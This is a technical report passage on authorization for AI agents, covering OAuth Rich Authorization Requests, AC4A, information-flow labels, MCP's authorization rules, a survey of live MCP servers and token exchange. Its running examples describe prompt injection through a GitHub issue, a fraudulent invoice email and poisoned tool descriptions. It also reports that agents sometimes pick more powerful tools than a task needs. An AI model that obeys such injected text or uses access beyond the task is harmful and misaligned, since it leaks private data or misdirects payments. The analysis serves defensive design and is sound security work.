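| Argument values | Issues with the status "open" | 1,200 euros to one account number |

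For the GitHub task, a read-only permission would have prevented the pull request, and a limit to one repository would have protected the private files. Neither kind of limit would help in the invoice example, where only an argument in the tool call is wrong.

Argument checks work better on numbers and names than on free text. The body of a pull request is also an argument, but no simple rule can detect whether a sentence in it came from a private file. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) therefore also recommends limiting how much of a tool's output reaches the model and removing sensitive fields.

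### The invoice as a scope and as a structured request

With an ordinary OAuth scope, the payment agent's request to the bank might contain only this:

```
scope=payments
```

Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, a 2023 standard also known as RFC 9396, add a parameter that carries structured data. Their main example is a bank transfer, and the invoice fits the same fields:

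```
authorization_details=
[{
  "type": "payment_initiation",
  "actions": ["initiate"],
  "instructedAmount": {"currency": "EUR", "amount": "1200.00"},
  "creditorName": "the supplier",
  "creditorAccount": {"iban": "the supplier's account number"},
  "remittanceInformationUnstructured": "Invoice 4471"
}]
```

The authorization server must refuse a request whose type or fields it does not recognise. If it recognises them, it shows the details to the employee and attaches whatever the employee approves to the token. The payment interface can then reject a transfer with a different amount or payee, even if a thief has copied the token. The standard leaves the meaning of each request type to the interface's designer, so the bank's definition determines whether the token covers one transfer or several.

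An agent that writes its own requests can easily ask for too much. If one object lists "read" and "write" with "contacts" and "photos", it requests all four combinations, so a client that only needs to read contacts and write photos has to send two separate objects. The standard also has no general method for deciding whether one request is narrower than another, which will matter when one agent passes part of its authority to the next.

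A structured request can include a reason, but the client supplies it, so the bank can't use it to verify why a payment is being made. Lodderstedt and colleagues give an example from Norwegian health care in which the reason field contains "Clinical treatment". A bank could define a similar field, but a misled payment agent would enter "Invoice 4471" even for the fraudulent transfer.

The standard's common fields also do not record which data influenced the request. If the assistant takes the account number from the fraudulent email, the request will contain the fraudster's account number, and the bank will restrict the payment to that account.

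The standard lets an authorization server add details during approval, for example when a user selects which accounts a client can see. A bank could use this feature to have the employee choose the supplier from a list of saved payees, so that neither agent supplies the account number.

IETF's *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (2026), a draft from January, points out that RFC 9396 gives clients no way to discover what a particular server expects in a request, and proposes machine-readable descriptions. In the February version, a server that refuses a call can also return the exact details the client should have requested. This would suit an agent that discovers its needs as it works, but it would also let a hijacked agent collect permissions one refusal at a time, unless a person or a policy screens each new request.

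### Permissions for a plan that does not exist yet

The invoice is an easy case because the employee knows the payment in advance. Suppose instead that a developer asks an agent to find out why a program crashes. The agent might need the error log, then a configuration file that the log mentions, then the source code of another project. Nobody can list these files at the start because the agent has to read each one to find out which it needs next.

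Language models cannot yet reliably predict the list either. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) cites AuthBench, a test in which models set the permissions before a task begins. Frontier models withheld some access that the task required and granted some that it did not. Making every permission stricter or looser cannot correct both errors.

An agent's past tool use is an unreliable guide to the permissions it needs. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) tests eleven models on 544 tasks, each with three ordinary tools and three more powerful ones. Human reviewers discarded any task that the ordinary tools could not complete, yet agents still sometimes chose the powerful ones. A company that based permissions on its agents' past behaviour would make this unnecessary access permanent.

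Other systems derive permissions from the wording of the request. According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a system called PAuth divides a request into parts and works out a precise permission for each. But the division can be ambiguous, and a manipulated prompt may contain requests that go beyond what the user intended.

Judging each step in its current context does not fully solve the problem because, as Shi and colleagues point out, a harmless command that lists files may prepare for one that deletes them. In the GitHub demonstration, the step that looked harmless was reading a private file.

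### Why people stop reading approval prompts

The simplest alternative is to ask the user before every call. Claude Desktop did this by default at the time of the demonstration, and DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* notes that careful developers could have avoided the attack by checking each action. But Milanta and Beurer-Kellner observe, without giving a figure, that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching. This is understandable because nearly every approval request is for a harmless call, and the agent can't continue until the user responds.

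Even an attentive user could miss the attack. An approval prompt to read a private file looks normal to the file's owner because it shows only the one call, without the stranger's text that led to it. The access check is based on the same limited information.

Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, which describes work with GitHub on this problem, proposes asking for approval only when it matters, for example when an action would reveal information to someone who did not already have access.

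Shi and colleagues propose a numerical threshold. They multiply trust in what the agent has read by trust in its plan, then divide by the risk of the action. The agent proceeds if the result is high, involves the user if it is middling, and is blocked if it is low. The idea is sensible, but a company would first need to justify the number it assigns to its trust in an email, and the formula does not provide that number.

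### AC4A and permissions on resources

A framework called AC4A makes it easier to grant narrow permissions and change them during a task. Sharma and Grossman (2026), in *AC4A*, attach each permission to a resource, such as the calendar for June, and an action, such as reading. The same permission applies whether the agent calls a programming interface or uses a web page. For a call to an interface, the check works like this:

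1. AC4A intercepts the call.
2. A function written for the application translates the call and its arguments into the permissions it requires.
3. AC4A subtracts every permission that the user has granted.
4. The call goes through only if nothing remains.

Suppose an agent wants to read a calendar from 1 January to 15 February, and the application rounds this up to all of January and February. If the user has granted access only to January, AC4A denies the call because February isn't covered. The user's dashboard then shows the missing permission.

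Sharma and Grossman tested AC4A on a flight booking that involved Outlook Calendar, Expedia and a payment wallet. An agent with permission to read the calendar for June 2026 could not read July or add an event in June. Read access let it search for flights, but it needed separate permissions to book flight DL 1847 and to read the credit card. For an agent in a browser, AC4A covered the forbidden parts of the page before the agent saw them.

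These case studies show that the enforcement works on requests that Sharma and Grossman triggered deliberately. They do not measure how often the framework would block legitimate work or how much effort users would spend granting permissions. The framework also relies on each application's translation function, so an error in that function could let an agent read more than the user intended.

AC4A cannot yet express a condition such as "checkout under 200 dollars" without treating it as a separate type of resource, and a cap on supplier payments would have the same problem. Permissions also last until the user removes them, so an agent allowed to change one event on a certain date could later delete another event on that date. Sharma and Grossman leave open how to choose the right permissions. In one mode, a language model writes and grants them automatically, which they describe as "not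 secure at all" apart from the log it leaves.

Progent and Conseca, two systems that have been compared with AC4A, come closer to what the invoice task requires. Progent checks the arguments of individual tools, so it can restrict an email tool to certain recipients, for example. Conseca has a separate model write a policy for each task using only trusted information, such as the user's request, and ordinary software then enforces the policy. An injected email cannot influence that policy, but the company would still have to supply the account number from a trusted record.

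With AC4A, a permission limited to the Pac-Man repository would have stopped the GitHub attack. But if the task had required both public and private repositories, AC4A would have allowed every call.

### Rules that follow the data

Information-flow control can forbid a combination of calls that are each permitted on their own. Software labels each piece of data to record whether its source is trusted and who may read it, carries the labels over to anything derived from that data, and checks them before the agent acts.

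The rule for readers is a short piece of set theory. If an agent has read documents with permitted readers R₁, R₂, …, Rₙ, it may send the result to a group S only if

S ⊆ R₁ ∩ R₂ ∩ … ∩ Rₙ

Every recipient must have been allowed to read every source. In Microsoft's example, Alex's agent reads an email from Priya with sales figures and another from Marco asking about them. Alex and Priya may read the first email, and Alex and Marco may read the second. Only Alex may read both, so the agent may not answer Marco without asking.

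Trust labels combine in a similar way, and anything an untrusted source has influenced becomes untrusted. Microsoft applies both kinds of label to the GitHub attack. The stranger's issue makes the agent's context untrusted, and the private files make it private. A policy then forbids an agent with both labels from posting in public. An agent that works only on public repositories, or only on private ones, continues uninterrupted.

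Sometimes a user wants to publish private information. *Flowsh* (2026) describes a policy that allows this as long as no untrusted data could have influenced the decision. A developer's agent could turn private notes into a public announcement, for example, if it had not first read a GitHub issue from a stranger.

GitHub's server can now attach such labels to its results. The labelling code treats issues as untrusted even in private repositories, according to its documentation, pkg.go.dev's *ifc* (2026). But the code only supplies the labels, and a separate service has to enforce the policy. Microsoft describes the support in GitHub's command-line assistant as experimental, with rules for only some tools. It plans to work with the MCP community on a common proposal. The theory is decades old, but there is still no shared standard for using it between agents and tools.

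Stopping the invoice fraud requires the trust label, since no secret leaves the company. A policy that untrusted data may never influence a payment would stop the fraud, but it would also block the legitimate payment, because the genuine invoice arrives by email too. *SPA* (2026) describes more precise policies that require a particular argument to come from a trusted source. The company could take the amount from the email, up to a limit, but accept an account number only from its supplier register.

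### The cost in legitimate work

Labels tend to accumulate in an agent's context, and according to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), the context can quickly become too restricted to be useful, because one stranger's comment affects the labels on everything that follows. Two systems, CaMeL and FIDES, address this with a second model that reads untrusted text in isolation, so the text never reaches the planning model. The isolated model might, for example, extract an account number from an email and pass it on as a value that the planning model never reads.

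This isolation protects the plan but does not ensure that the value is correct. The fraudster's account number, for example, may be well formed. *APPA* (2026), which describes another flow-control system, acknowledges that a malicious agent can still choose a false value from those the rules allow.

In tests, APPA achieved 64.2 to 91 per cent utility, roughly the share of legitimate work it completed, and no attack succeeded in 1,320 protected runs. Between 9 and 36 per cent of the work therefore failed, although some of it might have failed without protection. If the runs were independent, the true attack success rate could still be about 0.2 per cent, and this estimate applies only to attacks like the ones tested.

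*Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) compares two flow-control systems on 105 attacks from AgentDojo, a standard benchmark. Every model tested resisted all the attacks even with enforcement switched off, so these tests can no longer show how much protection the systems add. The result is encouraging, because in 2025 Claude 4 Opus fell for an attack written in plain English. But developers have had time to prepare their models for a public benchmark, and an attacker can keep trying new wording.

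The arrangement of agents also affects how much utility is lost. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) reports correlations of up to 0.96 between features of an agent network and its loss of utility. Giving sensitive tools to specific agents can reduce this loss. In the invoice example, this supports keeping the bank connection with a payment agent that never reads mail.

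*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* finds no agreed way to evaluate such controls and recommends measuring wrongful refusals, delays and the burden on users as well as blocked attacks. The acceptable rate of refusals depends on the task. If a bank refuses one in three payments to new accounts, an employee can phone the supplier and complete the payment by hand, but developers would probably switch off a guard that blocked one in three coding tasks.

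## The Model Context Protocol's authorization rules and their use

GitHub's server follows the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024 to connect agents to outside tools and data. MCP saves developers from writing a separate connection for every pairing of agent and service. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports over 400 million monthly downloads of the protocol's developer kits, so a gap in MCP affects many agents.

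MCP standardises the messages between a client, which is part of the agent's application, and a server, which offers tools. The client sends `tools/list` and receives each tool's name, plain-language description and inputs. The application gives this list to the model. When the model picks a tool, the client sends `tools/call` with the arguments. Some servers run on the user's own computer and take their credentials from that computer's settings. The authorization rules cover remote servers, which clients reach over the web.

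Suppose the payment agent now reaches the bank through a remote MCP server at an accounting service. The server offers a tool called `pay_invoice` and calls the bank's interface itself.

### From a refused call to an access token

The revision of 28 July 2026 treats the MCP server as an OAuth resource server and the MCP client as an OAuth client. The authorization server may belong to another company. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets out the sequence:

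1. The payment agent's client calls the accounting server without a token. The server refuses and tells the client where to find its metadata, a short machine-readable description of the server.
2. The client reads there which authorization server to use.
3. The client fetches the authorization server's own metadata and checks that the issuer named in it matches the address it looked up.
4. The client obtains an identifier, unless it already has one.
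5. The client creates a one-time secret and opens the employee's browser at the authorization server. The request contains a value derived from the secret, the scopes the client wants and the address of the accounting server.
6. The employee approves, and the browser returns an authorization code to the client.
7. The client exchanges the code and the secret for an access token, naming the accounting server again.
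8. The client sends the token with every call, and the accounting server checks each time that the token was meant for it.

Most of these steps are ordinary OAuth. Discovery matters more for agents because a general-purpose client may connect to a server its developer has never heard of. Discovery also gives an attacker more places to interfere. The table lists the main rules and the attacks they address. In it, "should" marks a recommendation that a developer may set aside for good reason.

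| Rule | Strength | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| The issuer in the metadata matches the address the client looked up | Must | A false authorization server poses as an honest one |
| The client proves that it started the request, using the one-time secret (PKCE) | Must | A thief redeems an intercepted authorization code |
| The authorization server names itself in its response | Should, but the client must check any name it receives | The client takes an honest server's code to an attacker's server |
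| The return address exactly matches a registered one | Must | An attacker diverts the authorization code |
| The MCP server accepts only tokens issued for it | Must | An attacker reuses a token from another service |
| The MCP server never passes the client's token onward | Must | A further service trusts a token meant for someone else |
| Access tokens expire quickly | Should | A thief keeps using a leaked token |

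The third rule was added in July, according to the Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026). PKCE can't replace it because, in a mix-up attack, the client believes it is dealing with the attacker's server and sends it the PKCE secret along with the authorization code. If an honest authorization server leaves its name out of its response, the client has nothing to compare. Including the name is currently only recommended, but the maintainers expect a later revision to require it.

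Authorization is still optional in MCP, so a remote server that lets anyone call its tools conforms to the protocol. The July fixes, which Dissanayaka (2026) describes as "non-negotiable requirements" in *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization*, are mandatory only for developers who implement authorization.

### A token for one server only

Steps 5 and 7 include the accounting server's address because of RFC 8707, a 2020 standard called *Resource Indicators for OAuth 2.0*. The authorization server limits the token to that address, which is called the token's audience.

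Suppose the payment agent also uses a currency converter from an unknown developer, and the converter and the accounting service trust the same authorization server. If the tokens did not specify an audience, the converter's operator could present the token it receives to the accounting service. Specifying the audience allows the accounting service to check that the token was meant for the converter and refuse it.

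This works only if the authorization server supports audiences, as the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) acknowledges. The client has to send the address whether or not the server supports them, and the MCP server has to find a way to confirm that it is the intended recipient. The restriction also doesn't prevent a token stolen from the accounting service from being used there, since MCP's standard tokens are bearer tokens.

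### Why a server may not pass a token onward

To call the bank, the accounting server must act as a client itself and get a separate token from the bank's authorization server. MCP forbids the easier option, token passthrough, in which the server forwards a bank token it received from the payment agent.

The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* describes risks beyond theft when a server forwards tokens without checking them. The accounting server may be unable to tell its own clients apart, and the bank's log may show the request as coming from someone other than the accounting server. An investigator looking for the missing 1,200 euros would then start in the wrong place. A thief with a stolen bank token could also relay requests to the bank through the accounting server.

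Two separate authorizations create a problem of their own. Suppose the accounting service uses one fixed identifier at the bank for all its customers' agents, and lets any new client register itself:

1. The employee approves the accounting service at the bank, which stores a cookie in the browser to remember this.
2. An attacker registers a client with the accounting service and gives the attacker's own return address.
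3. The attacker sends the employee a link that starts an authorization for this new client.
4. The employee clicks. The bank finds the cookie and skips its approval screen.
5. The accounting service sends its authorization code to the attacker, who exchanges it for a token.

The accounting service has become a confused deputy because the bank's approval covered the service and the attacker used that approval. MCP therefore requires such a server to ask the user to approve each new client before contacting the bank. The approval page must name the client, list the permissions and show where the result will go.

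### Which tool, and which arguments

An accounting server that follows all these rules must still decide what a valid token permits. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) requires servers to "implement proper access controls" but leaves the meaning of "proper" to them. Servers are allowed, but not required, to hide tools that the caller's scopes don't cover.

When a token lacks a scope, the server should refuse the call and name what is missing. For the invoice, the refusal might look like this:

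```
HTTP/1.1 403 Forbidden
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer error="insufficient_scope",
                         scope="payments:write"
```

The client then requests a new token with this scope and every scope it requested before, so that it keeps the permissions it needs for other work. Because the procedure has no step for giving up a scope when a task ends, access only grows. An agent that needed to change a supplier's record once in March may still be able to do so in September.

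The client's first request can also be too broad, because if the server doesn't name the scopes it needs, the client requests every scope listed in the server's metadata. *Security Best Practices* defends this by arguing that a general-purpose client can't judge which scopes matter, so the user should decide on the approval page. It also warns that users abandon approval pages with too many scopes, and that a stolen token with broad scopes does more damage. Requesting every listed scope is therefore safe only if the server's developer has kept the list short.

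A server may determine the required scopes from a call's arguments. The accounting service could define a scope for payments of up to 1,200 euros to one supplier, but a client written by someone else would not be able to interpret it. Rich Authorization Requests, which can express the invoice exactly, is not on the list of standards that MCP's authorization builds on.

The July revision makes arguments easier to check in transit. A server can mark an argument to be copied into the web request's header, where a gateway can read it without opening the message. An enforcement point could then compare a supplier number in the header with the company's register. Developers should not mark sensitive values this way, because every intermediary can see them.

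### Whether to believe a tool's description

The model chooses tools by reading descriptions written by the server's developer. In tool description poisoning, the developer of a malicious server hides instructions for the model in this text. The currency converter's description might include an instruction to look up a supplier's "current" account number with the converter before any payment. The converter returns the fraudster's account number, and the model passes it to `pay_invoice`. The audience rule doesn't help, because the client sends the right token to each server and the false number passes between them through the model.

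*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Hasan and colleagues found tool poisoning in 5.5 per cent of 1,899 servers. Reading every tool description before connecting does not make a user safe, because a server may change its tools later and the rules for tools don't oblige the client to ask the user again.

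MCP also has annotations, which label facts such as whether a tool only reads data or might destroy it. Clients must treat these labels as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. Justin Spahr-Summers, who co-created MCP, asked during the original review how a client could use a label it knew it couldn't trust. The maintainers never really solved this problem. A March post on the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog describes the outcome as a compromise in which every label is a hint, and acknowledges that "an untrusted server can lie" about deleting files.

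The hints have some value when one company runs both the agent and the server, because it can skip approval for tools marked read-only and require it for destructive ones. By default, a tool without labels counts as potentially destructive, though clients vary in how strictly they apply this rule. For servers run by strangers, the post recommends network controls or sandboxing, which confines software to a restricted environment.

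GitHub and OpenAI co-wrote a proposal for trust and sensitivity labels after running into gaps in their own use of MCP. It was still a draft in April, according to the Model Context Protocol group that works on annotations. The labels could help a client detect when a session contains all three parts of Willison's "lethal trifecta", but a dishonest server could still send false labels.

The remaining safeguard is human approval, which the protocol recommends but does not require. Applications should show the user the inputs of a call, let the user refuse it, and log tool use for audit.

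### What the bank learns

Because MCP bans token passthrough, the accounting server sends the bank a separate token issued to the server itself. The bank can check this token properly, but no MCP rule requires it to be narrower than the payment agent's token. The agent might have permission to pay one supplier while the server's token covers every payment from the company's account. The bank can't enforce the agent's smaller limit if the accounting server fails to do so.

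Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, reach the same conclusion from the July text. They credit MCP with stopping the reuse of tokens across servers, but find that it neither narrows authority at each handover nor records the agents involved. Both work for VotalAI, which sells a product that provides such controls, but anyone can check this finding against the specification. MCP's core rules do not require the OAuth extension that can record intermediaries.

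The July revision documents how to attach a trace identifier to MCP messages. If the assistant, the accounting service and the bank all kept it, an investigator could match up the entries in their logs. However, the identifier is only a label, so the bank could not rely on it when deciding whether to pay.

Some servers stop tracking the caller's identity even earlier. Zhou and colleagues cite a finding by Huang and colleagues that MCP servers commonly store an authorization and reuse it for later calls, whoever makes them.

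### A measurement of 7,973 live servers

Zhou and colleagues, mostly at Fudan University, measured how remote servers handle authentication in practice. They searched FOFA and Shodan, two search engines that index internet-connected devices and services, for traces typical of MCP and found 28,715 candidate addresses. They then sent each address the opening message of an MCP connection and kept the 7,973 that answered correctly. They checked 100 by hand and found one that was not an MCP server.

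| Authentication | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |
| Fixed token or key | 2,312 | 29.00% |

The first row is less alarming than it looks, because most of the open servers that the researchers sampled at random were tests or demonstrations without sensitive data. But one server, which a company had meant for internal use, let anyone query more than 5,000 customer records with names, phone numbers and addresses.

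To follow a complete authorization on each OAuth server, the researchers needed a client identifier there, so they kept only the 1,118 servers that advertised dynamic client registration, which lets a client register itself automatically. They then removed 387 duplicates, 32 servers that turned out to need no authentication, 7 that behaved abnormally and 573 that they could not test, including 316 behind strict corporate access controls. This left 119 servers, about 5 per cent of those with OAuth.

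The researchers connected to these with Visual Studio Code's Copilot and recorded the traffic. Their software looked for nine types of flaw by watching the traffic and by sending altered requests, such as one without the PKCE value or with a different return address. They checked each alert by hand, used their own accounts and stopped before reaching anyone's data.

Every one of the 119 servers had at least one flaw. The most common were these:

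| Flaw | Servers |
|---|---|
| Anyone can register a client with any return address | 114 |
| The server accepts requests with PKCE missing or weakened | 81 |
| The approval page doesn't show the return address | 72 |
| The server accepts a return address that the client never registered | 28 |

The paper reports 325 confirmed flaws, although its counts for the nine types add up to 335. The difference doesn't affect the main result.

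All 119 selected servers offered dynamic registration, and the flaw found in 114 of them is a flaw in dynamic registration. A server that lets unknown clients register will also accept new return addresses unless its developer restricts them. The finding that every server had a flaw therefore applies to servers with open registration. It can't be extended to the other 1,310 OAuth servers or to those behind corporate firewalls, which the search engines miss.

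The flaw is still serious. On a server that gave AI coding tools access to error reports, an attacker could register a client, send a victim a link and receive the authorization code once the victim approved the request. PKCE would not have stopped this, because the attacker started the request and so knew the secret. Seven of the nine vulnerability identifiers the researchers obtained are for this flaw.

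None of the nine tests checks whether a server rejects tokens meant for another service, or whether it passes tokens onward. The study therefore can't show how many servers follow either rule. It also dates from May, two months before the current revision.

### Which rules are missing and which are unused

The missing PKCE checks are mostly a failure to follow existing rules. MCP has required clients to use PKCE since March 2025, yet two thirds of the tested servers let a client leave it out or weaken it. Ordinary OAuth providers also have such gaps. Philippaerts and colleagues, whom Zhou and colleagues cite, tested 100 of them and found that 97 left at least one known threat unaddressed. PKCE could be weakened at 43 per cent of the providers that supported it. The owner of the open customer database also had several established ways to require a login and used none of them.

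This is partly because MCP went from no authentication requirements to a full OAuth framework in about a year. Dhamsania (2026) warns in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times* that older servers may not have kept up. Zhou and colleagues suspect that many developers built only what they needed to get a connection working.

Open registration is harder to blame on developers, because MCP itself recommended dynamic registration in March 2025. Zhou and colleagues want the recommended limits on return addresses to become mandatory. The July revision instead deprecates dynamic registration, with at least twelve months before removal. Its preferred replacement has the client publish its name and return addresses in a document at a web address it controls. This prevents an attacker from claiming another company's domain as a return address under that company's name. A program on the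 victim's own computer can still impersonate a client that receives its codes there, so the authorization server should show an extra warning. Like other MCP rules, the replacement has no effect until servers adopt it.

Better compliance with the existing rules would not have protected the invoice. To limit `pay_invoice` to one account and 1,200 euros, someone still has to combine MCP with Rich Authorization Requests. No rule lets a client verify a tool description from an unknown provider, and a protocol may not be able to supply one. In the meantime, the accounting service can make `pay_invoice` accept only an invoice number and look up the account in its own supplier register, so that neither the model nor the converter has an account number to change.

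## OAuth token exchange: losing security context between agents

MCP makes the accounting service use a separate token at the bank, but that token need not record who asked for the payment. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693; Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, 2020), a standard that extends OAuth, defines how a program can trade a token it has received for a new one that works at the next service. The new token can identify the user and every program that has acted for that user, if each authorization server along the way includes them.

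### The invoice payment in three handovers

The request to pay invoice 4471 passes from the assistant to the payment agent, then to the accounting service, then to the bank. Suppose for now that all four trust the same authorization server. The exchange before the second handover goes like this:

1. The payment agent receives the assistant's call, with a token that identifies the employee.
2. The payment agent sends this token to the authorization server as the subject token, which represents the person behind the request. It adds an actor token that identifies the payment agent itself, and names the accounting service as the target.
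3. The server validates both tokens and applies its policy. If the subject token has a `may_act` field, the server can check that the field names the payment agent.
4. The server issues a new token for the accounting service.

If every server keeps all the information, the tokens contain these claims, which are the statements a token makes about its user and its use:

| Claim | Assistant to payment agent | Payment agent to accounting service | Accounting service to bank |
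|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Employee | Employee | Employee |
| Client | Assistant | Payment agent | Accounting service |
| Audience | Payment agent | Accounting service | Bank |
| Scope | `payments:write` | `payments:write` | `payments` |
| Actor | Assistant | Payment agent; before it, the assistant | Accounting service; before it, the payment agent and the assistant |

Even in this best case, the last token may permit more than the first. Agents need attenuation, which means narrowing authority at each handover so that the receiver can never do more than the giver. RFC 8693 allows a narrower token but does not require one, and it has no method for comparing the accounting service's `payments:write` scope with the bank's `payments` scope.

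As with Rich Authorization Requests, a client that lists two scopes and two services in a token exchange request is asking for both scopes at both services. Jones and colleagues advise clients to limit the access they request, and they allow the server to refuse requests that are too broad.

### Shared credentials, impersonation and delegation

Many agents never use token exchange because they log in as a person. The OpenID Foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (2026), written by a group that studies threats to agent identity, calls this the most pressing threat to agent systems. People give agents their passwords, session cookies, OAuth tokens and API keys (fixed secret codes for calling a service). Group members report that private equity firms have assistants log in to email and SharePoint as the firm's partners to research acquisitions.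 At some insurers, agents decide claims while logged in as human adjusters.

These reports show that regulated firms do this, but not how often. If the payment agent used the employee's login, the bank couldn't tell the agent's payments from the employee's or cut off the agent without locking out the employee.

This gap is mostly a failure to use what the standard already offers, since OAuth has long been able to give software its own credentials. The OpenID Foundation group blames haste, because identity teams report getting days instead of months to connect an agent. Some services also leave companies little choice. In March 2026, most interfaces for calling language models directly, including those of OpenAI and Anthropic, still required API keys.

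Token exchange allows either impersonation or delegation. With impersonation, the payment agent sends a subject token without an actor token and receives a token that identifies only the employee, so the next service cannot distinguish the agent from the employee. This is still safer than sharing a password, because the server can limit the token to certain actions, a short time or a single use.

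With delegation, the agent keeps its own identity, and the token identifies both the employee and the agent. The server decides whether to issue such a token, so an agent that requests delegation might not get it.

### Earlier actors are for information only

With delegation at every step, the bank would receive a token like this one, shown without its timestamps:

```
{
  "sub": "employee",
  "client_id": "accounting-service",
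  "aud": "bank",
  "scope": "payments",
  "act": {
    "sub": "accounting-service",
    "act": {
      "sub": "payment-agent",
      "act": { "sub": "assistant" }
    }
  }
}
```

The outermost `act` identifies the current actor, and each nested one identifies the actor before it. Jones and colleagues require services to consider only the top-level claims and the current actor when controlling access. Earlier actors in the delegation chain are "informational only".

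Suppose the bank wants to telephone the company whenever an agent that reads outside mail has taken part in a payment request. The assistant is such an agent, and the token identifies it, but the bank is not allowed to base its decision on that entry. It can consider the employee, the scope and the accounting service.

The restriction is prudent because the server signs the token as a whole, and the standard does not require a separate signature for each handover. *Delegation Chain Splicing in OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693)*, a note sent to the OAuth mailing list in February 2026, argues that the recorded history can therefore be false even when the token's signature is valid.

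The OpenID Foundation group describes a similar four-hop chain, in which a person's request passes through a personal agent and a specialised tool agent to an external service agent. The last service may see only "Agent D", without the person or the other agents. The group says existing token formats do not represent such a path cleanly. This is slightly overstated, since RFC 8693 has a place for the whole path. The larger problem is that servers may leave the path out and that services can't rely on it when it is included.

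Several proposals try to supply the missing rules. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan et al., 2026) defines six profiles for preserving, extending, disclosing and validating the path. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) addresses the related problem that different kinds of token have no consistent way to represent an actor. Both are individual drafts, so neither a bank nor an accounting service can yet assume that the other supports them.

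### What can drop out, and where it could go

Five kinds of context can disappear between the employee and the bank:

| Context | How it gets lost | Existing field that could carry it | What is still lacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person | A service calls the next one with a token of its own | `sub` | Use of the field at every handover |
| The intermediate agents | A server issues a token without their names | Nested `act` | Rules for verifying and relying on earlier entries |
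| The purpose | A broad scope replaces the task | `scope` or `tctx` in a transaction token | Shared terms for tasks |
| The limits | Each service has its own scopes | `authorization_details` from Rich Authorization Requests | A general way to check that one grant is narrower than another |
| The origin of the data | The model copies a value from an email into a request | A custom value in `rctx` or `tctx` | A standard label and a trustworthy source for it |

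The origin of the data matters most in the fraud case, and it is the hardest information to pass between agents. The `rctx` field of a transaction token describes the circumstances of a request, such as the caller's IP address. A company could add a value meaning "account number taken from an email", but no standard defines one. The agent's platform, not the model, would have to supply this value, because a misled model could list the supplier register as the source.

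### Transaction tokens inside one company

Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman (2026), in *Transaction Tokens*, a draft from the IETF's OAuth working group, describe a token that keeps the details of one transaction together. It is valid only within one trust domain, a group of systems under common security controls, such as a company's own network. A central service issues and signs it at the start of the transaction. Suppose the company's gateway requests one as soon as the employee submits the task:

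```
{
  "txn": "a unique transaction number",
  "aud": "company.example",
  "sub": "employee",
  "scope": "pay.invoice",
  "req_wl": "company-gateway",
  "tctx": {
    "invoice": "4471",
    "supplier": "S-88",
    "amount": "1200.00",
    "currency": "EUR"
  }
}
```

The assistant and the payment agent pass this token along unchanged. Each service that receives it checks the signature, the trust domain and the expiry time, which should be at most minutes away. A misled assistant cannot change the values in `tctx`, such as the supplier, without invalidating the signature. The payment agent's code can then look up supplier S-88 in the company's register and ignore the account number in the email.

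The protection depends on when the company requests the token. If the assistant requests it after reading the fraudulent email and includes the new account number, the central service may sign that number, and every later service will receive it intact. Tulshibagwale and colleagues let the central service determine values itself and choose which programs may supply them. In their example, a gateway may provide a transaction amount but a later service may not.

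The draft is stricter about attenuation than RFC 8693. The central service must refuse to issue a transaction token if the token's scope would be wider than the original token's, or if the service cannot determine the original scope. If a program later requests a replacement, the service may narrow the permitted actions but not widen them, and it must keep the same user, transaction number and trust domain.

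An attacker who steals a transaction token can still reuse it until it expires. Services can record transaction numbers and reject repeats, but this is difficult when several copies of a service run without shared records. The draft also requires a replacement token to preserve the chain of programs that requested earlier tokens, but it does not define how.

*Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026) proposes an extension that fills part of this gap. The extension adds a field to the token that records the agent that started the chain, the agent acting now and the number of agents so far. Each agent should request a replacement token before it calls another service, so that the central service can update these values and stop the chain if it gets too long. A company can also rank agents by how far it trusts them. The token then keeps the lowest rank in the chain, which prevents an untrusted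 outside agent from gaining a higher rank by sending its request through a trusted internal one.

The first and current fields identify both agents when there are only two, but with three, the middle agent appears only in `req_wl`. Raut changes this field to a comma-separated list of the programs that requested tokens, while version 11 of the main draft defines it as a single program, so the two documents are not yet compatible.

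Raut's draft also uses `act` differently from RFC 8693, where the outermost entry identifies the current actor. The draft keeps the first agent in that entry throughout the transaction and puts the current agent in a separate field. A service that supports only RFC 8693 would therefore wrongly identify the assistant as the program making the payment.

The agent count can also be wrong, because it omits any agent that forwards its token without requesting a replacement. Raut's draft is an individual submission, and its May version was set to expire on 23 November 2026.

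### Crossing from one company to another

The accounting service is outside the company's trust domain, so it may not accept the company's transaction token. Schwenkschuster, Kasselman and colleagues (2026), in *OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains*, describe how to continue the chain:

1. The payment agent finds the accounting service's authorization server.
2. It exchanges its current token at the company's own authorization server for a signed grant addressed to the accounting service's server.
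3. It presents the grant to that server, which verifies the company's signature.
4. The accounting service's server issues an access token that works at the accounting service.

The accounting service repeats the procedure with the bank. Each pair of domains must agree beforehand to trust each other's signing keys. This draft is the closest of the repairs to becoming a standard, since it had reached the publication queue by August 2026, according to the IETF's page for Schwenkschuster and colleagues.

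Either server may add, remove or change claims. Sometimes it has to, because the same person may be "johndoe" in one domain and "doe.john" in the other. But the draft does not define a format for the translated claims, and listing the services already involved is optional. The company could therefore comply with the draft by sending the bank either a complete account of who asked for what or only the employee's name.

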